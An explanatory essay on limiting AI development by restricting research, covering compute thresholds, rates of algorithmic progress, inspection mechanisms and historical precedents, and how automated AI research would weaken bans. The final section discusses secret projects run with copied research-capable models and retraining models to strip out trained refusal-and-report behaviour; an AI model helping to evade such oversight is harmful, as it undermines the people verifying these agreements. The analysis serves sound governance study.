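# How the automation of AI research would weaken limits on human researchers

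## Why would a limit on AI development have to cover research as well as computing power?

Restraint in AI development means deliberate limits on how far or how fast developers advance artificial intelligence, from slowing the work to halting it. Proposals for restraint often begin with computing power, because building the most capable systems takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. But chips account for only part of the advance. Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computing power, and limiting chips alone would not stop that work. A research restriction would address this by forbidding or supervising certain kinds of work on AI methods.

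A limit on research restricts what people do. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team advocates an international halt, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that restrictions on human researchers will achieve far less if AI systems can do AI research themselves. Developing such systems would therefore make restraint far more difficult.

That claim assumes that limiting AI development requires restricting research, and whether this is true depends on how developers build AI systems.

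### What goes into an AI model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The leading models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. During training, a program sets these weights by running enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusting them step by step to improve the outputs. Running the finished model is called inference. Engineers measure the computing used in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs now probably take more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

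Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the trained model. The weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A government that wants to keep a dangerous model from spreading therefore has its best chance before the training run starts.

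The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, names three inputs to progress: computing power (compute), algorithms and data. More compute allows larger models and datasets, better algorithms get more out of each operation, and better data gives the model more to learn from. For the most compute-intensive models, training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Over the same period, the compute needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of roughly two to six a year. A limit on training compute would restrict the growth in compute but not these efficiency gains.

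### A draft agreement with both kinds of limit

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and a colleague at MIRI (2025) describe what a full regime might look like. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the advance toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They concede that the political will for it does not exist. Their proposal is still the most useful worked example available because it gives numbers.

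The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The agreement would separately ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is the further training a model gets after pre-training, the first and usually largest phase. This ban is included because, by the drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of them have open weights and can't be recalled, but states could still stop anyone from reworking them heavily.

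Scher and colleagues deliberately set the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold low to leave a buffer against better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would have covered it.

To enforce the thresholds, states would gather every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored data centres. (Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia chips, cost around $500,000 in 2025.) The cluster limit follows from these thresholds. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could do small experiments, but a prohibited run would be very slow.

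Under the draft, a control division would sort all restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue under monitoring, while banned research would have to stop, and member states could not fund, teach, publish or host it. States would check compliance largely by keeping track of researchers, through means such as interviews and whistleblowers. Article VIII of the draft lists the restricted topics. Another version of that article, *Article VIII*, has important differences and appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

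| Subject | Report by Scher and colleagues | Website version, *Article VIII* |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Improvements that would significantly raise general-purpose capabilities toward superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute required | Any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient |
| Dispersed training | Distributed methods that would allow superintelligence development outside monitored sites; methods designed to evade the thresholds | Distributed or decentralised methods; methods optimised for widely available or consumer hardware |
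| AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Within the article's general scope, with no category of their own | A separate category |
| Chip fabrication | Advances in making AI chips or their components | The same |
| Chip design | Faster or more efficient AI chips | The same |
| Exemption | Application-specific work such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery | None in the article |

The website's version is broader on almost every point. Its first category would cover an engineer who made an existing chatbot cheaper to run, while the report's version probably would not. But Scher and colleagues justify the research ban partly by the "fast grind" of algorithmic progress, and if that progress consists of many modest improvements, the report's clause about dramatic savings would miss most of them. In their commentary, they call for a ban on all research that might make AI more efficient to train,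 which is closer to the website's wording than to the report's. Neither version specifies which topics are controlled and which are banned. The control division would decide that.

### How better methods erode a threshold

According to Barnett, a training threshold works only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and any model developers can train below the threshold is safe. Algorithmic progress gradually undermines both conditions by reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. After enough progress, a permitted training run produces a model that the threshold was meant to prevent. With further progress, developers can train that model on an unmonitored cluster. The draft agreement partly addresses the first problem by restricting every run above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved techniques, but it does nothing about unmonitored clusters.

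How fast this happens depends on a number that nobody knows well. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, but the lowest and highest estimates measure different things.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months. Their estimate excludes post-training, which frontier developers now rely on heavily.

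The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) by Aaron Scher, one of Barnett's co-authors on the draft agreement. He measured how quickly the training compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. For each score level on an index of ten benchmarks, he took the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for low compute and fitted a line through them, whose slope gives the yearly reduction. The average across levels, using weights he chose by judgement, was about 60 times a year, but the median was only 16. He expected 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

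In the comments on the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with more compute. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44× instead of 60×, with the median still at 16×, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections remained. Newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks than to real work, and models that reason at length before answering shift some computation from training to inference, where this method does not count it. Even so, the critic predicted that a score reached in September 2025 by a DeepSeek model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 3 × 10²³ a year later, nearly 13 times less, and Scher called that quite likely. If so, a model with that score would go from banned to permissible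 under the draft agreement within a year.

Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 estimate, has since raised his figure too. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he puts the rate at around 10 times a year once all training compute is counted, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". The results he tabulates from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) vary widely: 6 times a year from the main method, 20 from an alternative, and about 10 from direct observation of pairs of models, with single observations running from 2 to 400. One pair had to be excluded because GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on a fifth of the compute, which would imply an improvement of more than 200 million times over a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three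 lower estimates, between 3 and 4 times a year, including a 2025 guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

The effect on a threshold is simple to work out. If a model needs *C* operations today and the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, it drops below a threshold *T* after log(*C*/*T*) ÷ log(*r*) years. Take a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, about the scale of the largest current runs, and the two lines of the draft agreement:

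| Fall in required compute per year | What the figure measures | Time until the model fits under 10²⁴ FLOP (the ban) | Time until it fits under 10²² FLOP (no oversight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | Ho's 2026 best guess, all training | 2 years | 4 years |
| 16 times | Scher's median for catch-up, 2023–2025 | 20 months | 3.3 years |
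| 60 times | Scher's weighted average for catch-up | 13 to 14 months | 27 months |

Governments could lower the compute threshold over time, but they would then have to shrink the permitted cluster too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the cluster size inspectors must monitor falls at the same rate as the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, a limit of sixteen H100s becomes about five after one year and about one after two and a half. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, the limit reaches one chip in about fourteen months. After that, the rule would have to cover consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

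Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold by itself, equivalent to roughly two years of progress. Regulators would have time to react to a steady decline in the requirement, but another invention like the transformer might give them no warning.

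Two considerations lengthen the times in the table. The first is that some of the fast catch-up Scher measured came from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI points out that if a field's biggest training runs stop at some level, distillation can help developers reach that level with less computing power but cannot take them beyond it. If governments act before anyone has trained a dangerous model, developers will have no such model to copy, so the slower estimates are the better guide. The faster estimates apply if governments act afterwards.

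Algorithmic progress may itself depend on growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of older and newer designs and found that the advantage of the newer ones rises with scale. A modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Most of the measured gain came from two changes whose benefits grew with compute, the move to transformers and a better ratio of data to model size. If this is right, a cap on training compute would also slow much of what looks like algorithmic progress. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions extrapolate a long way, to 10²³. Ho gives the conclusions weight but notes that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which he attributes to better data. If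 he is right, a restriction on research would have to cover people who curate and generate training data as well as people who design networks.

### Halting, slowing and pacing

Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restriction on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. The table shows a limit on computing power lasting at least a year even at the fastest rate, but it assumes a hundredfold gap between the limit and the dangerous model, which nobody can guarantee. A government that only forbade runs larger than those already completed might have a margin of three, which would last less than six months at 10 times a year and one year at 3 times a year. A lower limit would add a year for every factor of ten at Ho's rate, but each reduction would put more ordinary users of computing under supervision. Whatever the margin, models below the limit would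 improve from the first day. The case for restricting research seems sound even on the slow estimates if a halt is meant to last for years, though compute limits might be enough for a stop of a few months with a generous margin.

The answer also depends on the aim. A halt, as in the draft agreement, would stop general capabilities from advancing, possibly for decades. A slowdown would only lower the rate of advance, and a cap on compute is enough to produce one. Researchers often multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency to get "effective compute". If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. If training compute were frozen at today's level, the threefold growth in efficiency would remain, which on a logarithmic scale is about 40% of the earlier pace. With Ho's figure of tenfold efficiency growth, it would be nearly 60%. If Gundlach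 and colleagues are right, the remainder would be smaller. A government satisfied with that slowdown could leave research alone for some time, but one that wanted slower progress would have to limit research too.

Pacing is a newer, looser term. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for mechanisms that would make later coordination possible, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Pacing in this sense could mean slowing, pausing or keeping the speed within chosen bounds.

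Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same equipment as stopping it, because a state that wants high assurance must be able to see what its own developers and its rivals are training. He grants that governments satisfied with much less assurance, say through legal liability or company reporting, would not need most of this equipment. Research does matter more to pacing AI development than to a plain compute cap. The signatories worry about how fast AI systems might improve AI, and limiting the size of training runs affects that speed only indirectly.

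## How do restrictions on human researchers work, and have they worked before?

A ban on research has to restrict people, because inspectors cannot count ideas. Governments have done this by keeping physicists from publishing, requiring licences to export code, paying weapons scientists to do civilian work and withdrawing funding from virologists. How well each measure worked depended a good deal on how many people could do the research and on what else the research required.

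### What restrictions on people rely on

Few people can do research at the frontier of a difficult field, and training a replacement takes years at university and then more years in a good laboratory. The historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that most of the key physicists in the Soviet bomb project came from institutes in Leningrad, and that the country had built up its physics community through the 1920s and 1930s. Stalin could order a crash programme in 1945 only because the country already had these physicists.

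Researchers also leave traces when they change jobs, cross borders or stop attending conferences. An employer who wants fifty specialists has to approach more than fifty, and those who decline can tell others about the offer.

Fear of punishment also restrains researchers. Most have careers and families and don't want to go to prison, so a law with a credible penalty deters many who would never meet an inspector. Researchers may also object to the work themselves, in which case they can refuse to do it, or do it and tell others about it.

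### How many people matter

The number of people to watch depends on who counts as a researcher. Scher and colleagues, in the notes to their draft agreement, start from the contributor lists that companies publish with their models: 470 names for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and between 168 and 199 for each of three Chinese models. These add up to 2,708. Other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, don't publish enough detail, so the drafters raise the total to about 5,000. They also give figures for narrower and wider groups.

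| Group | Estimate by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of Amazon's AGI lab would trust with the computing budget for a frontier model | Under 150 |
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| Attendees of the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
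| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

These figures are rough. Three months earlier, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the same proposal, Aaron Scher (2025) had put the technical staff of the top companies at only 1,000 or 2,000. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) gives a range from thousands to tens of millions and calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

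That seems the right order of magnitude for a research ban. The few hundred people at the top matter most for a secret project, which would need someone able to run it. But if algorithmic progress comes largely from many modest improvements, thousands of less famous people can contribute, and a ban has to cover them too.

Tens of thousands of researchers are also few enough to interview every year. If one interviewer could see 200 researchers a year, 250 interviewers could see 50,000. Interviewing ten million people at the same rate would take 50,000 interviewers and would amount to mass surveillance.

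### What a criminal ban might achieve

Scher expects that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. He calls this estimate informal and speculative, and says it is sensitive to how credible enforcement is. He cites work on deterrence for the general point that people and companies weigh how likely they are to be caught and what would happen if they were. He adds that investors would pull out and that the work would become stigmatized. These reasons make a large fall plausible, but he doesn't derive the range from a model, a survey of researchers or the record of an earlier ban.

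The consequences vary a lot even within his range. Ho's 2026 best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, up from threefold in his 2024 estimate. At the newer rate, better methods close a hundredfold gap between a dangerous model and a training threshold in two years. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, closing the gap would take 20 years with a tenth of the effort and 200 years with a hundredth. That assumption probably overstates the delay, because research groups duplicate one another's work and a field that loses most of its people loses some of that duplication. If progress slowed only with the square root of effort, closing the gap would take about 6 years with a tenth of the effort and 20 years with a hundredth.

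The effect of restrictions also depends on who continues the research. Criminal law deters a doctoral student or a company with shareholders much more than it deters a scientist whose own government has asked for the work and promised protection. A government project could well recruit some of the best researchers. An average fall in research of 95 percent would offer little reassurance if most of the remaining 5 percent took place in one well-funded secret laboratory.

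### How inspectors would watch researchers

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with a research ban. Roughly half act on people, and the rest on code, chips or models. He considers three kinds of violator: established AI companies, which are well known and generally obey the law; academics and other researchers with few resources, some ideologically motivated; and governments running secret projects.

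Companies can cooperate with inspectors, so the checks on them look like ordinary regulation. Under pre-registration, companies and researchers whose lawful work is close to the banned kind would submit their research plans in advance. American universities already do this for experiments on human subjects, and drug companies do it for clinical trials. Pre-registration mainly prevents accidents, but it also removes an excuse, because if inspectors find someone doing banned work, either a reviewer made a mistake or the researcher evaded the register. Pre-registration is difficult because nobody is good at predicting where research will lead.

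Under a system of review before publication, researchers would submit their results at the end of a project to the authorities, who would check them for banned work before anyone else saw them. American agencies can already forbid inventors to publish or even use their inventions under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Review before publication limits how far a discovery spreads, but it happens too late to prevent the discovery. It would also require computer scientists to change their habits, since some of them work semi-publicly in shared code repositories.

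Auditors could also work on site at a company that has promised to stop frontier research and only sell its existing models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 to observe daily operations. An AI auditor's job would probably be harder, because banned research and permitted product work can look much the same on a screen. As a cheaper supplement, Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no banned research is under way. He concedes that this would not stop a highly competent adversary. American chief executives sign similar statements about their companies' accounts and face criminal penalties for lying.

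People running a hidden project will not register their plans or admit an auditor, so finding one depends on informants and intelligence services. Scher's model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The precedent is imperfect because a secret state laboratory pays no penalties that could fund a reward, and an employee who reports it may be in physical danger. Because of that danger, the draft agreement would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, as the United States did for Cold War defectors under a 1949 law that admitted up to a hundred a year with their immediate families. Scher and colleagues are hesitant about cash rewards because governments might see them as paying their citizens to betray them.

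Inspectors could also interview researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. An official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the foreign inspectors, but this would make it harder for the researcher to confide in them. Lie detectors would help only a little. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

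To find banned research, intelligence services would intercept communications, follow payments for hiring or chip rental, and recruit sources. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START let each side monitor the other by its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reads the open scientific literature for signs of undeclared work, and it has used intelligence from member states, for instance on undeclared enrichment in Iran. AI research is harder to find than a nuclear programme because it leaves few physical traces apart from its chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips.

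Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the most effective ways to find secret projects. In his 2025 talk, he called the full set of mechanisms "a kitchen sink approach" and said verifying the research ban was one of the plan's weak points. In his later paper, he also warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression. The four historical cases below are a better guide to what to expect than the list of mechanisms, although none involved a worldwide ban on research.

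### Nuclear secrecy, 1939 to 1949

In 1935, before most of his colleagues thought there was anything to hide, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his idea for a chain reaction would not work, and felt that secrecy was alien to science. He tried again in early 1939, after the discovery that uranium nuclei can split. If each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction might follow, and possibly a bomb.

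*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened from the participants' letters. Only two groups were then running the crucial experiment on neutrons: Szilard and Enrico Fermi's at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris. Szilard's circle proposed that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but that editors delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington agreed to support the plan. Fermi disliked secrecy but was willing to go along with his colleagues.

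Joliot refused, which was enough to end the plan. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter that one American group had sent to a journal before everyone had joined. Weart found more reasons. The French had been told, wrongly, that an American group had already announced their result. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted by two refugees, they needed discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and they assumed the Germans would learn the secret anyway. In April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed in both countries.

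A voluntary restriction on publishing worked in 1940, when Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Authors of withheld papers could expect publication later, with the original date. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any law to enforce its control and about eighteen months before the United States entered the war. It helped that the field was small and that nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal. The fall of France also helped, because it changed the minds of physicists who had opposed secrecy a few months earlier.

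One withheld result that may have mattered a great deal was Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. German physicists measured the same quantity later in 1940 and got it wrong. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is hard to judge because the German project had other troubles. Holloway describes a fragmented community of physicists. Its leading figure, Werner Heisenberg, named a very small sum when the armaments minister asked how much money he needed.

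Secrecy also alerted a Soviet scientist to Western work on a bomb. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Moscow already had other evidence, because in October 1941 a Soviet agent had passed it a British report on the feasibility of a bomb.

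After the war, the U.S. Congress made secrecy permanent in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. All data on making or using atomic weapons became secret by default, or "born secret" as lawyers call it, even if a private citizen produced them. Anyone who disclosed them without permission risked prison. But competent outsiders could work out much of this information. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012) describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania started from Smyth's published account in the autumn of 1945 and worked out parts of what it had deliberately omitted. By early 1946 they had a book manuscript. When physicists discussed releasing the withheld wartime papers on plutonium, the editor John Tate wrote in a letter quoted by APS News (2024) that the ones about to appear contained nothing Smyth had not already indicated.

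The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Espionage helped, but Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built one without it, though more slowly. By 1941 two of them had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. They started from a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, who had wondered whether to publish it.

In 1945 the Soviet Union lacked uranium. Its atomic project employed perhaps a thousand people early that year and more than 600,000 by 1951, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it. A shortage of experts had made secrecy possible in 1940, but it did little to hinder a large state that had trained its own. The episode is evidence about how long a government can contain knowledge, but it is weak evidence about whether researchers would stop work if everyone had to, since the United States never stopped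 its own research.

### Cryptography and the export rules

In 1954 the American government began to treat encryption as a munition. Exporting it without a licence became a crime, and researchers risked prosecution for working with colleagues abroad. Agencies also used the Invention Secrecy Act to impose secrecy orders on inventors. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of these orders on patents related to cryptography over the decades. For years the government had a near-monopoly on the best methods.

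Academics broke the government's control over encryption by publishing their research openly. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and a practical system, RSA, followed in 1978. By the early 1990s the programmer Phil Zimmermann had put a free encryption program on the internet, and campaigners were printing algorithms in books and on T-shirts. American software companies complained that they had to sell weaker products abroad, and online commerce needed strong encryption.

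In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt communications strongly but let police decrypt them with a court order. It dropped the chip in 1996 after protests from companies, scientists and civil liberties groups. That year it also took most commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in 2000 it removed most of the remaining limits on retail and open-source software. Courts had meanwhile begun to treat computer code as protected speech, although Scher points out that the best-known ruling is not strongly binding as precedent.

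Once cryptographers had published their methods, the scarcity of experts no longer helped the government control encryption. Inventing RSA took rare talent, but a competent programmer could implement it from a few pages and run it on an ordinary computer. AI methods pose a similar problem because, as Scher notes, algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure.

The comparison still somewhat understates how well a ban on AI research could work. The cryptography rules mainly controlled exports and left Americans free to do the research at home, while the draft agreement would forbid the research itself. A new AI method also needs many chips to produce a frontier model. But companies that mainly wanted to export better software helped undo the encryption rules, and the AI industry has much more to lose. In his 2025 talk, Scher put Nvidia's market value alone at $4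 trillion.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of people who knew how to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons faced losing their jobs. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills abroad, so they paid them to do something else. The International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of an American programme to secure Soviet weapons, opened in 1994. It kept former weapons researchers employed on peaceful projects and in contact with scientists in other countries. A 1992 law also allowed the United States to give up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists.

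Scher and colleagues cite the Center as a precedent for keeping track of where researchers work, and as a sign that incentives can complement penalties. They don't estimate how many of its scientists would otherwise have gone to work for a hostile government. That number would be hard to establish, because a physicist who stayed in Russia might have stayed without the grant. The programme made sense only because expertise was scarce, since paying the people who already knew weapons design would have achieved nothing if others could easily have learned it.

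The fear behind the programme is also an obvious objection to restricting AI research. A country that bans the work may drive its best researchers to one that doesn't. The history of the atomic bomb gives reason to take this seriously. Fermi left Italy because its race laws affected his wife, and Szilard fled the Nazis. In 1940 Peierls and another refugee in Birmingham, Otto Frisch, showed that a bomb would need only kilograms of enriched uranium, which led Britain to investigate and then pursue a bomb. After the war the Soviet Union took about 200 specialists from Germany. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, became a key figure in producing uranium metal for Soviet reactors and received the country's highest civilian honour.

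Scher says governments already work hard to stop soldiers and intelligence officers from defecting with what they know, and could use the same methods on AI researchers. This would be a severe step for a democracy. Intelligence officers accept such limits when they take the job, but most AI researchers joined a private company and have broken no law.

Paying researchers to work on something else would be a gentler method. Paying 10,000 of them $500,000 each would cost $5 billion a year, which large governments could afford. Many would not need the money, because the draft agreement permits work on applications such as drug discovery, and companies would still want to hire them for it.

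The strength of this objection depends mostly on which countries have signed an agreement. If the United States stopped alone, researchers could move to countries with plenty of chips and capable colleagues. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months anyway. If both the United States and China signed, researchers would have far fewer places to go, and the members would refuse to sell AI chips to most of those places.

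### A funding pause and a secret programme in biology

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities, sometimes including the ability to spread more easily, to understand the danger. In January 2012 scientists studying the H5N1 bird flu virus voluntarily paused some of this work for 60 days and then extended the pause to about a year. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments while it reviewed the risks. It lifted the pause in 2017.

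Scher points out that the government paused only its own funding, although many people remember this as a ban on the research. A laboratory with other money could legally continue, but doing so put its future federal grants at risk. This gave the government considerable influence over a small field that depended on public money. It has much less of this influence over frontier AI, where private companies pay for most of the research and withdrawing government grants would hardly slow them. The pause shows that governments can interrupt a line of research without policing every laboratory, provided they control something the researchers need. The pause lasted three years and did not apply abroad.

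Biology also provides the most worrying example of a secret state programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of such weapons, but it went on developing them for two decades. Its secret organisation, Biopreparat, employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, smallpox and plague. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, publicly confirmed the deception in 1992. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence services to notice a large secret AI project, with its many researchers and chips, but they are less sure about a few people exploring a new approach on common hardware. Biopreparat is a reason for some caution about large projects too, since it continued for years despite its size and the treaty.

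Unlike the convention, the draft AI agreement would have a system of verification. If its Executive Council received credible information about a violation, it could order an inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to request similar inspections, but none has ever used it.

Under the draft, the Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, the two countries with the most capacity to cheat, and either could presumably block an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting each country run its own independent verification effort, with full access to everything the coalition's inspectors learn.

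The small size of the profession helps inspectors most in detecting secret AI projects, which would still need staff. If fifty leading researchers left their jobs in the same year and nobody could say where they had gone, a rival government would have good reason to ask. It could not infer a secret project from a halt in publications, as Flerov did, because under a ban everyone would have stopped publishing on the forbidden subjects. It would instead need to know where the researchers were, which is why the draft agreement includes monitoring the employment of people who used to work on the banned topics.

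## What changes when AI systems can do the research?

Tracking researchers helps a government find a secret project only if the project needs researchers, as it would today. Scher observes that most AI research takes both human experts and compute, but that it will take only compute once models become good enough at the work. A violator could then do the research even if a restriction denied it human experts.

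*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research as a cycle in which researchers come up with ideas and choose among them, design experiments, run them (sometimes across many machines, while watching for failures) and analyse the results, which lead to new ideas. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading companies, but writing code is only one part of this cycle. Automation is partial while some of the tasks still need people, and full when none do. A research-capable model is one that can do most frontier AI research without human researchers.

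If AI research were fully automated, restrictions on people would fail for fairly obvious reasons. Partial automation weakens them too, but seeing how takes some arithmetic.

### Copies in place of experts

Experts take years to train, but a trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can run as many copies as their chips allow, each with all the skills of the original. Scher calls AI systems "trivially copyable". If a government persuades a leading researcher to stop, the laboratory may never find a replacement, but it can start another copy of a model if the government shuts one down.

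Copying also removes the delay of training researchers. Soviet institutes took two decades to train the physicists who built the bomb, whereas a state could acquire automated researchers by copying about a terabyte of data. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how small groups might use AI to seize power, estimates that an AI worker could put in about five times the hours of a human one, because it could work around the clock. When a better model appeared, the laboratory could replace every copy at once instead of waiting for each researcher to learn new skills.

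A long ban on human research probably becomes more effective with time, because experts retire or forget what they knew and no students replace them. But if someone hid a copy of an AI model on a disk the day the ban began, that copy would be just as able to do the research ten years later.

Inspectors would also have less to look for, because starting ten thousand copies of a model leaves none of the traces that recruiting people does. The chips, their electricity supply and the building that houses them would still be visible, but Scher warns that smaller models able to run on consumer hardware would be especially hard to detect.

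AI systems that do research are in one respect easier to watch than human researchers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that these systems produce extensive logs and written reasoning as they work, which makes their research easier to audit. A company can also monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Scher likewise expects fewer legal and moral objections to intensive monitoring of AI systems. This helps inspectors at a data centre they know about and can enter, but not at a hidden one, because its operators keep the logs.

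Automating AI research would weaken the deterrent effect of a ban. A model has no career or family and cannot go to prison, so the law can only threaten the people around it. Scher informally guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but that figure depends on how many people would still be willing to do the work. While people do the research, most of the effort disappears if 95 percent of them obey the law. With a research-capable model and a data centre, one person could do a great deal of research without persuading anyone else to join. The success of a ban would then depend much less on the typical researcher and much more on the most determined person with access to chips.

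Human researchers can also refuse to do the work or tell others about it. Forethought notes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and that this dependence spreads power through a society. On a smaller scale, the head of a secret laboratory depends on engineers, any of whom may resign or talk, but AI workers could remove this dependence.

Developers could try to restore it by training models to refuse banned research and report it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call such models "AI whistleblowers". They acknowledge that people could remove this behaviour or never build it in, but note that anyone who did so could also blow the whistle. However, a laboratory might need only a few trusted engineers to retrain a model once, whereas a human research programme depends on its whole staff staying silent for years.

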